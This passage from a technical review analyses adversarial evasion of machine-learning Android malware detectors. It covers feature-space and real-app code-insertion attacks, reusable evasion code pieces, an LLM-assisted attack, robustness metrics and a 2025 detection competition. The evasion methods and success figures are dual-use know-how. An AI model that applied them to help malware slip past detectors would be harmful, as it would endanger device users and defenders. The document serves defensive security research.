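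Generic obfuscation had little effect. The test used about 1,500 malware samples from a second collection, each obfuscated in seven ways. Every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, because the obfuscation tool left the manifest mostly intact and most of its methods didn't hide the names of system calls. But some of these samples were also in the Drebin collection, so the detectors' training data may have included the original versions.

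White-box attacks lowered detection far more. As mentioned earlier, it fell to 60% after two changes for the ordinary SVM and fifteen for Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, but these figures give a factor of 7.5.

The bounds affected which features the attack changed most often. Against the ordinary SVM, it most often added a call that reads the text of an incoming message. Only 2.4% of malware already had this call, and it carried 0.25% of the detector's total absolute weight. Against Sec-SVM, the attack most often removed the call that reads the network operator's name, which 46% of malware contained. This call carried only 0.04% of the total weight, not far above the 0.01% that perfectly even weights would give.

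It isn't clear how much of the 7.5-fold improvement, from two changes to fifteen, applies to attackers who only add features. Demontis and colleagues simulated one such attacker and another who can also remove features from the code, but they don't specify which attacker these numbers describe. If it was the one who can do both, an attacker limited to additions would need at least as many changes. If it was the one who only adds features, an attacker who can also remove them might need fewer than fifteen changes, since attacks on this Sec-SVM favoured removals.

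Melis and colleagues give a clearer figure for additions. They trained five kinds of detector on 60,000 apps and simulated attacks on them using 1,000 malware samples, assuming an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and could only add features. They repeated this five times on each of two app collections. On both, evading Sec-SVM took more than 20 added features on average.

### Attackers who don't have the weights

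In the 2017 test, Sec-SVM also withstood the substitute-model attack better than the other two detectors. Demontis and colleagues still list its performance against this attack, and against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, as a possible weakness. Imitation attacks were less effective. The researchers suggest retraining the detector often and varying the training data so that attackers can't learn enough about it.

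Their substitute model was trained on a random sample of the same collection, an advantage few real attackers would have. Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017), in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, tried a case less favourable to the attacker. They simulated eight attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data, the feature list and the learning method. Attackers without the training data used 5,650 other apps, a set less than a twentieth the size of the Drebin collection. The harmless apps were downloaded separately from Google Play, but the malware still came from Drebin.

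The target was an ordinary linear SVM, without bounded weights. Attackers who knew the features but not the training data could still reduce its detection rate to zero. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector, but guessed that it used permissions and API calls, reduced the rate to 12%. Knowing the learning method made little difference if the attacker's substitute detector was also linear. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was a much poorer substitute.

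These figures are for attackers who could also remove API calls, component names and network addresses. Abaid and colleagues count adding $n$ features and removing another $n$ as modifying $n$ features, so their budget of ten corresponds to 20 changes in the 2017 study. Attackers who could only remove features were much less successful. One who knew the training data but not the features reduced detection only to 55%.

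Attackers can also succeed without knowing the weights. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used a language model to propose features to add, one at a time, and a second model to judge whether the result still looked malicious. The researchers knew the type of features the detector used but not its training data or weights, and their attack succeeded on up to 97% of samples after an average of three attempts.

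### When malware has the same features as a harmless app

An attacker who can change enough features may be able to give malware the same feature vector as a harmless app. A detector that receives only the vector must then classify both files the same way. If 1,000 harmless apps and ten malicious ones share a vector, the detector can catch the ten malicious apps only by raising 1,000 false alarms. Changing the weights or using a more flexible learning method can't prevent this.

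An attacker who only adds features can make malware match a harmless app's features exactly only if that app already has all of the malware's original features. Malware with a web address that no harmless app contains, for example, will always differ from harmless apps in at least that feature.

Demontis and colleagues report that, after many changes, imitation attacks produced malware whose feature vectors were almost the same as those of harmless apps. As evidence, they plot how the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets became very similar for the two groups. But similar averages don't prove that individual apps are indistinguishable. Suppose every harmless app has either both of two features or neither, while every malicious app has exactly one. Each feature could then appear in half of each group, but anyone who looked at both together could tell the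 groups apart.

Maiorca, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, distinguish between weaknesses of the learning method and weaknesses of the features. Some modified malware has a combination of features that was rare or absent in the training data, and retraining on such files can teach the detector to flag them. Retraining doesn't help when the malware's features match those of harmless files, because the detector would need different features to tell them apart.

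They express this as a division of the additional errors caused by an attack. Let $E$ be the error rate on unmodified files and $E_a$ the error rate when the malware has been modified. If $f^*$ is the best possible detector for the unmodified files and $f'$ the best possible one for the modified files, then

$$E_a(f^*) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E_a(f') - E(f^*)}_{\text{due to the features}} + \underbrace{E_a(f^*) - E_a(f')}_{\text{due to the learning method}}$$

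Suppose an attack raises a detector's error rate from 2% to 30%, and the best detector for the modified files would still have an error rate of 12%. Of the 28 percentage points added, 10 are due to the features and 18 to the learning method. Better training, including bounded weights, can reduce only those 18 points.

Maiorca and colleagues simulated attacks on malware detectors for Flash, a discontinued format for web animations, using 1,593 malicious and 4,235 harmless files. The detectors counted how often each of more than 4,700 elements occurred in a file, and the attacker could only add elements. After 100 additions, none of the SVMs detected any of the malware. Retraining on up to 5,000 modified samples didn't make the linear SVM noticeably harder to evade, although it helped some of the other detectors.

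They attribute the disappointing result of retraining to the features, but their measurements suggest that most of the modified files were in blind spots. They estimated how much the malicious and harmless files overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The overlap fell from 0.05 before the attack to 0.01 after 50 additions, so the modified malware looked less like harmless files than the original malware did. Against a retrained detector, the overlap was 0.04, which suggests that retraining forced the attacker to imitate harmless files more closely.

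The estimate is rough because it reduces thousands of features to two dimensions and assumes that the files follow bell-shaped distributions. Still, it gives little reason to think that these attacks had reached the limit of the features. That limit follows from simple logic, but a failed round of retraining doesn't prove that an attacker has reached it.

### Measuring how evenly a detector spreads its evidence

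Simulating attacks on a nonlinear detector can take thousands of steps for each malware sample. To estimate more quickly how hard a detector is to evade, Melis and colleagues measured how evenly a file's features contribute to its score.

One measure divides the average absolute contribution by the largest. The other uses $F(k)$, the share of the total absolute contribution that comes from the $k$ largest. For $m$ features, it is

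$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\left[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m}F(k)\right]$$

This is 0 if one feature provides the whole contribution and 1 if all contribute equally. Here are both measures for some files with four features:

| Shares of the total contribution | Average divided by largest | Measure based on $F(k)$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 0.63 | 0.6 |
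| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 |

The first measure is the same for the two middle rows because they have the same largest share. The second measure is lower for the third row, where two features provide 80% of the total instead of 60%.

To see whether evenness predicts robustness, Melis and colleagues attacked malware samples by adding features and gave each sample a robustness score. The score is $e^{-\ell}$, averaged over different budgets, where $\ell$ is the detector's loss on the modified sample. It's 1 if the detector still classifies the sample correctly with no loss and approaches 0 as the loss grows. They then calculated the correlation between this score and evenness, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. These are the results for the measure based on $F(k)$:

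| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression (another linear method) | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SVM with curved boundaries | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The relationship was fairly strong for most detectors but weak for ridge regression on the newer apps. Among the five detectors, those with more even contributions also tended to have a higher detection rate under attack, averaged over budgets of 1 to 50 added features.

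A linear detector uses the same weights for every file, so the evenness of those weights, as opposed to that of the contributions in a particular file, can't explain why some files are easier to disguise than others.

The evenness of contributions can also be misleading, because it doesn't include the margin. Melis and colleagues give two examples for Sec-SVM. In an app from the FakeInstaller family, the average contribution was 66% of the largest, and an attacker had to add 31 features. In an app from the Plankton family, the average was 53% of the largest, but the attacker had to add 39 features. Both examples use the same kind of detector, so the Plankton app probably had the larger margin. It also had many more features that could add to its score, about 204 compared with 43, judging by the published percentages.

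For a linear detector with yes-or-no features, sorting the weights gives the exact number of features an attacker must add, and it takes hardly any longer than measuring evenness. Evenness is therefore most useful as a quick check on nonlinear detectors.

### Tests that don't match the attack

Some attack simulations come from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, ran such a simulation on linear detectors trained on about 100,000 Android apps. Allowing each feature to change by up to 0.10 reduced the F1 score by 68% to 84%.

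Such a test makes sense for a measured quantity, such as a file size rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so if the test moves that feature from 0 to 0.10, rounding it to a possible value restores the original app. A defender therefore can't use the drop in F1 to work out how many whole features an attacker would have to add to evade a detector like Drebin.

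This kind of test can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a malware file has a margin of 2 under both detectors. Detector A has ten features with a weight of −1, detector B has 1,000 features with a weight of −0.1, and the file contains none of these features.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduction in score if every feature rises by 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Does the file evade detection? | No | Yes |
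| Whole features the attacker must add | 3 | 21 |

Detector A is safer than B when the test makes small changes to every feature, but B is much safer against an attacker who adds whole features. Sec-SVM resembles B, so a test that uses small changes would give it a worse score for spreading its weights.

Another mistake is to attack only malware that the detector already flags and then report the result as a detection rate. Suppose one detector flags 50 of 100 malware files before an attack and 40 afterwards, while another flags 95 before and 57 afterwards. Under attack, the detectors catch 80% and 60% of the files they flagged at first, but 40% and 57% of all the malware. The second detector catches more malware both before and after the attack.

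Abaid and colleagues used only malware that Drebin had already detected, so their curves start at 100%. They found that a random forest was the hardest detector to evade, but this resistance is of little use if the detector misses most unmodified malware. In their test on unmodified apps, a random forest trained on the Drebin data detected only about 4% of the malware, or about 50% when they trained it on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

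Some of their curves also rise again as the attacker changes more features, because the simulated attacker ran out of suspicious features to remove and started removing harmless-looking ones, which raised the score. A real attacker would have stopped. If the budget is a maximum, the detection rate under the best attack cannot rise as the budget grows, so a rising curve means the simulated attack is too weak.

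Most tests also use training and test apps from the same period, as the 2017 study did with its random splits. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that such tests don't show how a detector's vulnerability changes as apps and malware evolve.

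## Testing the detector on modified apps that still run

In the simulated attacks above, the attacker switched individual features from 0 to 1. Attackers can rarely edit a real app this precisely. An attacker who copies code from a harmless app must also copy whatever that code depends on, so one addition can change many features at once. The number of changed features may therefore be a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

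### One addition, eight features

Suppose an attacker wants to add a particular API call because the detector gives it a negative weight. The call needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares them may contain further calls or refer to other parts of the app it came from. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra features that come with an intended change side-effect features. If $x$ is the original feature vector, $\delta$ the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects, the modified app has the vector

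$$x' = x + \delta + \eta$$

Side effects depend on what the code needs to work, not on the detector's weights, so they may lower or raise the score. A piece of code that contains a very harmless-looking feature can still raise the score overall if the code around that feature looks suspicious. The same piece can also affect two apps differently, because a feature that an app already has can't be added again.

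Take the earlier example of a file with a margin of 1.1 and a detector with no weight below −0.2. The attacker must add at least six features, which sounds like six separate edits. But suppose a single piece of harmless code adds these eight:

| Features in the piece | Weight of each | Effect on the score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six harmless-looking features | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| One feature the detector ignores | 0 | 0 |
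| One slightly suspicious feature | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| All eight | | −1.15 |

One edit puts the score 0.05 below the threshold. The guarantee still holds, since the attacker added at least six features, but it gives no protection against an attacker who can add them all in one edit.

Side effects can also help the defender. If the suspicious feature had a weight of 0.3, the piece would lower the score by only 0.9 and the detector would still flag the app. A large positive weight can offset the benefit an attacker gets from a piece of code, which is another reason to combine a tight lower limit on the weights with a loose upper one.

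### Counting pieces of code

A defender can adapt the guarantee to pieces of code. If no weight is below $-c$ and no piece adds more than $s$ features with negative weights, one piece lowers the score by at most $sc$. An attacker facing a margin $m$ therefore needs at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m}{sc} \right\rfloor + 1$$

pieces. In the example, $sc$ is 1.2, so the formula gives one.

Tightening the limit on the weights can still make evasion harder. If the six negative weights shrink to −0.1 and the margin stays at 1.1, each piece of this kind lowers the score by 0.55. Two pieces with no features in common bring the score exactly to the threshold, and a third takes it below. The attacker now needs three pieces instead of one, and the minimum number of features rises from six to twelve. Both counts go up, but adding three pieces is much easier than making twelve separate edits.

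Finding the smallest number of pieces is harder than finding the smallest number of features, because pieces can overlap. Suppose a file lacks six features, each with a weight of −0.2, and has a margin of 1.1, so the attacker needs all six. One piece contains features 1, 2, 4 and 5, another contains 1, 2 and 3, and a third contains 4, 5 and 6. A greedy attacker starts with the largest piece and then needs both of the others, although those two are enough by themselves. The general problem is at least as hard as set cover, which is NP-hard. A defender who simulates a greedy attacker may therefore overestimate the minimum number of edits, whereas the greedy count of individual features was exact.

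### What a real change must satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements for a change to a real file:

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The attacker has a way of making the change | No code at hand contains the desired feature |
| Behaviour-preserving | The malware still does what it did before | The modified app crashes |
| Plausible | The result looks like a real app when someone inspects it | The app makes calls and never uses the results |
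| Able to survive preprocessing | The change remains after the defender cleans up the file | The defender discards unused permissions before scoring |

Earlier attacks often failed at least one of these. One kind changed only single lines of the manifest, which a defender can spot because the app never uses the permissions or components it declares. Another moved code between Android apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues later did, but most of the modified apps broke, on average after about ten changes. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that this attack would probably not have worked against Sec-SVM, because they found that evading it takes more than 50 changed features on average. Forcing more changes is therefore an effective defence against an attacker whose changes tend to break the app.

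The requirements also determine how the results of feature-space attacks carry over to real apps. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two statements about this. The first is that an attack on a real app can succeed only if there is a successful attack on its feature vector within the limits that the four requirements impose. This follows because any modified app has a feature vector, and if the app evades the detector, that vector is itself a successful feature-space attack. So if no additive attack on an app's features can evade the detector, no additive attack on the real app can either.

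The second statement gives a sufficient condition. If a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can turn any change to the vector into a valid change to the app, then an attack on the real app exists too. Image files nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but apps generally don't. An attacker can still succeed without meeting it, since one valid app that scores below the threshold is enough. Most real cases fall between the two conditions, so researchers have to modify apps and test the detector on them.

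### The experiment on 170,000 apps

In an experiment published in 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from AndroZoo, a large research collection. The apps dated from 2017 and 2018. The researchers labeled them using VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. An app counted as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three programs.

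They trained on a random 66% of the apps and tested on the rest. If they had tested only on newer apps, they couldn't have told whether malware escaped because of the attack or because malware had changed since training. They also considered a random split the hardest case for the attacker, since the detector's confidence is likely to be higher on apps that resemble its training data.

The simulated attacker knew the features and weights of both detectors, Drebin's ordinary SVM and a Sec-SVM with weights bounded at about ±0.25. The attack inserted code from harmless apps into a malicious app, where the code never ran, and chose each piece by its total effect on the score, including side effects. A low-confidence version stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold, while a high-confidence version continued until the score was in the range typical of harmless apps.

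The researchers attacked only malware that the detector already flagged. Every app that their software managed to produce evaded detection:

| Detector and attack | Modifications completed without a software error | Completed apps that evaded detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| SVM, low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| SVM, high confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

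The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research tool they used, and they see no obstacle in principle to modifying those apps too. But failures were nearly twice as common for Sec-SVM as for the SVM, possibly because evading Sec-SVM requires larger modifications, which give the software more chances to fail. If so, the bounded weights made the attack less reliable with the tools of the time.

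Counting every failure as malware that stays flagged gives the result most favourable to the detectors. Sec-SVM would still catch about 14% of the malware in the test set after the low-confidence attack, and the SVM about 9%, down from 69% and 90% without an attack. Even then, Sec-SVM's advantage of about 5 percentage points under attack was small compared with its 21-point disadvantage on unmodified malware.

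Evading Sec-SVM did require adding more features. The average of more than 50 is well above the fifteen changes that cut Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60% in the 2017 feature-space test. The two numbers come from different apps and measure different things, but part of the gap is probably due to side-effect features, which count toward the total but don't help the attacker.

The attack could add any number of features, and the feature arithmetic already predicts that almost any file will then evade a linear detector. If a file lacks 1,000 features with weights of −0.2, adding them all would lower its score by 200, far more than any realistic margin. The experiment provides new evidence about how hard it is to add enough features while keeping the app working.

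### Minutes per app, and less with reuse

Modifying an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) on a server with 48 virtual processors. Choosing what to add took almost no time. The researchers also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. This would reveal a crash at launch, but it doesn't test everything the app can do.

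Attackers can further reduce the work per app by reusing the same additions. Pendlebury, one of the researchers, looked for pieces of code that help many malware samples evade detection (*Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, doctoral thesis, 2021). The most effective piece got 4,413 of 4,503 detected samples (98%) past an ordinary SVM, and adding a second got all of them past it.

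This works because a linear detector gives a feature the same weight in every file, so the best features to add are nearly the same for all malware, apart from those a file already has. In a feature-space test, Pendlebury found that adding one fixed list of up to 20 features to every app worked almost as well against the SVM as choosing features for each app separately.

The pieces that worked on at least 90% of the malware added a median of 19 features each. A typical app in the collection had only about 50.

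These reuse tests didn't include Sec-SVM, however, and a single piece might be much less effective against it. The name of one app screen appeared in all but two of the most effective pieces, which suggests that the SVM gave it a large negative weight. Bounded weights would reduce the effect of such a feature. But with a lower limit of −0.2, six features at the limit are enough to overcome a margin of 1, and a piece with 19 features could contain six of them.

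An attacker may not need to know the weights either. Pendlebury also combined pieces in 1,000 random sequences. After five pieces, the median sequence got more than 90% of the detected malware past the SVM. However, he had collected the pieces for features that looked important in harmless apps, so they weren't arbitrary code.

### Would the extra code give the attacker away?

Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. A defender could reply that the count still matters if adding 50 features leaves more traces than adding five. Sec-SVM could then help by forcing the attacker to add enough features for another check to detect the attack, even if it couldn't stop the attack by itself.

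To see whether the modified apps stood out, Pierazzi and colleagues compared them with harmless apps on nine statistics, including file size, code complexity, and the numbers of permissions, API calls and web addresses. The vast majority of the modified apps were within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps. Apps modified to evade Sec-SVM tended towards the upper end, but they differed little from those modified to evade the ordinary SVM. The researchers infer that adding more features doesn't necessarily change the app much more.

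That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. An app can be larger than 99% of harmless apps and still fall within the 99.7% range. The researchers also looked at each statistic separately. A modified app at the 95th percentile on all nine statistics would pass nine separate checks that each flag the top 1%, but very few harmless apps may be that high on all nine at once. How few depends on how strongly the statistics are correlated, and large apps do tend to have more of everything. The researchers call the comparison qualitative, and they didn't train a detector to find modified apps.

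In early trials the attack added so many permissions that the researchers also had to cap the number of new ones and exclude those that Android classes as dangerous. Until then, the additions were visible in the apps' permissions, but a real attacker could hide them there by applying the same limits.

An extra check also uses up some of the defender's allowance for false alarms. If the whole system may flag at most 1% of harmless apps and the check for unusual bulk wrongly flags 0.4%, Sec-SVM can add only 0.6% more. Its threshold then has to be higher than if it had the full 1%, which makes Sec-SVM easier to evade.

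A defender could also try to remove added code that never runs, but Pierazzi and colleagues designed their additions to survive this and confirmed that a standard program optimiser left them in place. A defender could instead run the app and record what it does, since code that never runs leaves no trace. The attacker would then have to change the app's behaviour, which is riskier than adding inactive code. However, detectors that rely on behaviour can also be evaded. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a behaviour-based model from the pipeline of a widely known commercial antivirus product and tried to harden it against modified malware.

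On the evidence so far, Pierazzi and colleagues have the stronger case. They produced working apps in minutes, while the defender's reply depends on a second check that nobody in these experiments built. However, they didn't report how many pieces of code the attacker had to add to evade each detector. If evading Sec-SVM took three times as many pieces as evading the SVM, the bound would still have made the attack measurably harder, even though each piece was easy to add.

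### Training on realistic changes

If attackers add features in bundles, a defender can train on those bundles. Pendlebury tried this with the ordinary SVM and with a neural network using the same kind of features. During the last five passes through the training data, he repeatedly searched for the most effective pieces of code and trained the detector on malware containing them. He then ran a new search against the finished detector. For comparison, he trained another copy of the network on edited feature vectors, adding up to 40 features to half of the malware examples.

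| Detector | Unmodified malware detected at 1% false positives | Detected malware that evades after 4 pieces | After 10 pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM, ordinary training | 85.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SVM, trained on added code | 76.1% | 35.1% | 82.6% |
| Network, ordinary training | 90.0% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Network, trained on edited vectors | 87.7% | 38.0% | 66.6% |
| Network, trained on added code | 87.2% | 9.3% | 20.4% |

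Training on realistic additions helped the network far more than training on edited vectors, and the two reduced ordinary detection by almost the same amount. The SVM's detection rate fell by over nine percentage points, and it still missed most of the malware after ten additions. Pendlebury had expected this, because a linear detector has only one weight per feature and can't treat a feature differently depending on which other features are present.

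The gains apply to one collection of 1,395 pieces, which was used for both training and the final attack. An attacker who gathered different code might do better, but this would take more work. The expanded journal version of the 2020 study, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, also examines training on modified malware as a defence. It uses about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again finds that evading both Drebin and its hardened version is feasible, taking a few minutes per app on average.

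## Testing on newer apps and with larger attack budgets

Many of the experiments so far used training and test apps from the same period, but a deployed detector has to classify apps released after its training. A competition at the IEEE SaTML conference on machine learning security in April 2025 tested detectors on newer apps, with simulated attacks that could change up to 100 features. The organisers were Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, including Demontis, the first author of the Sec-SVM paper. They used Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines.

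### How the competition worked

ELSA, the European research project behind the competition, supplied 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 for training, nine in ten of them harmless, and another 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022 for the attack tests. An app counted as malicious if at least ten of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. The organisers left out apps flagged by one to nine programs, which removed many of the hardest cases.

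The competition had three tracks. In the first, the attack edited Drebin feature vectors, with budgets of 25, 50 and 100 changes. In the second, it modified real apps. Detectors in the first two tracks were allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless apps. The third track had no attack and measured how well detectors worked on newer apps.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won the first track with a detector called DeepTrust, report these results for it:

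| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

SVM-CB is another SVM with limits on some of its weights. C-PCT is a neural network trained on data from one period after another, in a way that favors repeating its earlier correct decisions.

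Bounding the weights lowered detection only slightly here. Sec-SVM detected 942 of the 1,250 malicious apps and Drebin 966, a difference of about 1.9 percentage points. Sec-SVM also flagged four more harmless apps, so at equal false positive rates the difference would probably be slightly larger. It would still be far smaller than the 21-point difference in the 2020 experiment on real apps, where Sec-SVM's training had converged poorly. The data and settings differ, but the competition suggests that a bounded detector doesn't have to lose that much detection.

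After 25 changes, Sec-SVM still flagged 187 malicious apps, while Drebin flagged only six. But 755 (about 80%) of the 942 apps that Sec-SVM had originally detected now evaded it. An operator who expected attacks of this size would still need another defence.

### Real apps and ageing

The second track used a more realistic attack that could only make changes that kept the app working, such as adding a permission or disguising the name of a screen. The attack software first tried each possible change on a copy of the app and discarded those that caused errors. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give the budget as 100 changed features, while ELSA's rules limit the amount of inserted data. Pulido-Cortázar's team didn't enter DeepTrust in this track, but they report its results on the same test.

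| Detector | Real apps, no attack | Real apps, after attack | Drift score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 0.793 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.782 |

Sec-SVM was again more robust than Drebin, but again lost most of its detections. C-PCT kept three times as many detections as Sec-SVM on real apps, although it had done much worse than Sec-SVM when the attack could edit feature vectors. Robustness to edited vectors was a poor guide to how the detectors would rank on real apps.

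The drift score in the last column summarises performance over a series of test periods. It comes from a 2019 evaluation framework, since extended as *TESSERACT* (2024). If $F_t$ is a detector's F1 in period $t$ and there are $N$ periods, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_t+F_{t+1}}{2}$$

The score is the area under the line connecting the F1 values, divided by the time the line spans, so a perfect detector scores 1. With F1 values of 0.86, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, the averages of neighbouring periods are 0.83, 0.78 and 0.74, and the score is their mean, 0.783. A detector whose F1 stayed at 0.783 throughout would get the same score, so the score doesn't measure how fast a detector's performance declines.

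The competition used four test periods. Their dates and sizes are consistent with one-year windows that overlap by half, which would smooth out short-term changes. Drebin scored highest of all entries, 0.022 above Sec-SVM, so spreading the weights over more features didn't make the detector perform better on newer apps.

*Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how linear detectors become less effective over time. It used the competition's data to compare apps from early 2020 with the training apps. About 60% of the screen names and 34% of the web addresses in the newer apps did not appear in the training data. All of the API calls and hardware features did appear, because Android defines them. A linear detector has no weight for a feature absent from its training data, so when new malware uses new screen names and addresses, its score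 loses whatever the older ones would have added.

Dropping the unstable features isn't a good solution. When Minnei and colleagues trained an SVM without the names of screens, services and other app components, it detected less malware in every quarter they tested. New malware often reuses parts of old malware, so even an unstable feature can be useful for a while.

### Limiting only the weights that age badly

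SVM-CB keeps the unstable features but restricts how much the detector can rely on them. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, start with an ordinary SVM and calculate how much each feature changes the average malware score per month. For feature $k$, this is

$$\delta_k = w_k\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the monthly change in the share of malware that has the feature. A negative $\delta_k$ means that the feature is lowering the malware score over time.

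The average malware score can fall because features with positive weights become rarer in malware or because features with negative weights become more common. In the 2014 data, reacting to the user unlocking the phone had a weight of 0.80, and the share of malware that did so was falling by 2.6 percentage points a month. Google's web address had a weight of −0.44, and the share of malware containing it was rising by 4.9 percentage points a month. Each change lowered the average malware score by about 0.021 a month.

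Angioni and colleagues then retrained the SVM with limits of ±0.8 or ±0.2 on the weights of the 100 features with the most negative values of $\delta_k$. On apps from 2015 and 2016, the ordinary SVM detected 76% of malware at first but only 29% by the sixteenth month. The version with limits of ±0.2 started below 70% but mostly stayed between 50% and 60%.

In the competition, however, SVM-CB had a lower drift score than both Drebin and Sec-SVM. A longer test suggests that its benefit may take years to appear. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on every year up to 2025, using an F1 score averaged over malware and harmless apps. Drebin with the SVM-CB method did worse than plain Drebin in each of the first four years (0.824 against 0.858 in 2015). From 2019 on it did better, and in 2022 it scored 0.687 against 0.616. The competition's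 test apps were at most two and a half years newer than the training apps. An operator who retrains every year would probably never see the benefit.

SVM-CB leaves most weights unlimited, which an attacker can exploit. In the 2022 experiment, it limited 100 of more than 465,000 weights. The published objective also leaves out the usual penalty on squared weights. A feature with a weight of −1 that is equally common in malware every month has a $\delta_k$ of zero, so its weight is not limited. If a file has a margin of 1.1 and lacks two such features, adding them is enough to evade detection. If every weight were at least −0.2, the attacker would need to add at least six features.

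SVM-CB also limits some positive weights, which does nothing to stop an attacker from adding features. This fits with its detection rate of only 4.2% after 25 changes, compared with 15.0% for Sec-SVM. SVM-CB's advantage over Drebin may come partly from its higher false positive rate.

The competition listed two versions of SVM-CB, with limits of 0.8 and 0.2. Their results in the first track are identical to four decimal places at every budget. Different detectors would be unlikely to match this exactly, so one may have been entered twice. Either way, the results don't show whether the tighter limit helped against attacks.

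### A sequence of networks trained on modified malware

DeepTrust combines two neural networks of the same design. Both went through adversarial training, in which they learned from files modified to fool them. An algorithm calculates which feature changes would increase the network's loss the most, makes some of them, and then updates the network on the result. The stronger training allowed up to 100 changes and used each batch of files ten times, while the weaker training allowed 75 changes and used each batch twice.

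The strong network also trained on softened labels, each the average of the true label and the probability of malware given by a random forest. If the forest gave a malware file a 60% chance of being malicious, the file's label was 0.8 instead of 1. This was meant to keep the network from becoming overconfident.

To evade DeepTrust, an attacker has to get past both the strong and the weak network. The strong network scores each app first and flags it as malware at 0.78 or above. Otherwise, the weak network scores the app and flags it at 0.5 or above. If neither flags it, an anomaly detector determines whether to accept the app as harmless immediately or return it to the strong network, which then uses a threshold of 0.5.

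The results for the individual networks put DeepTrust's lead over Sec-SVM in perspective:

| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Weak network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Strong network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

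At the same false positive rate, the weak network and Sec-SVM did about equally well, with and without an attack. The strong network was much more robust, but it flagged almost four times as many harmless apps and wouldn't have qualified for the competition. DeepTrust flagged 0.98% of harmless apps, just under the permitted 1%, while Sec-SVM flagged less than 0.5%. Lowering Sec-SVM's threshold until it also flagged 0.98% would raise its detection under attack, though probably not to 43%.

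### An attack that follows the score

The reliability of these numbers depends on how well the simulated attack searches. ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the model, but the attack in the first track was a genetic algorithm that used only the detector's output scores. It began with many lists of feature changes based on harmless apps and scored the malware with each list applied. It favoured the lists that gave the lowest scores, mixed them, replaced some changes at random and repeated the process until the malware evaded detection or a fixed number of rounds had passed. It could also remove features, but only of certain types.

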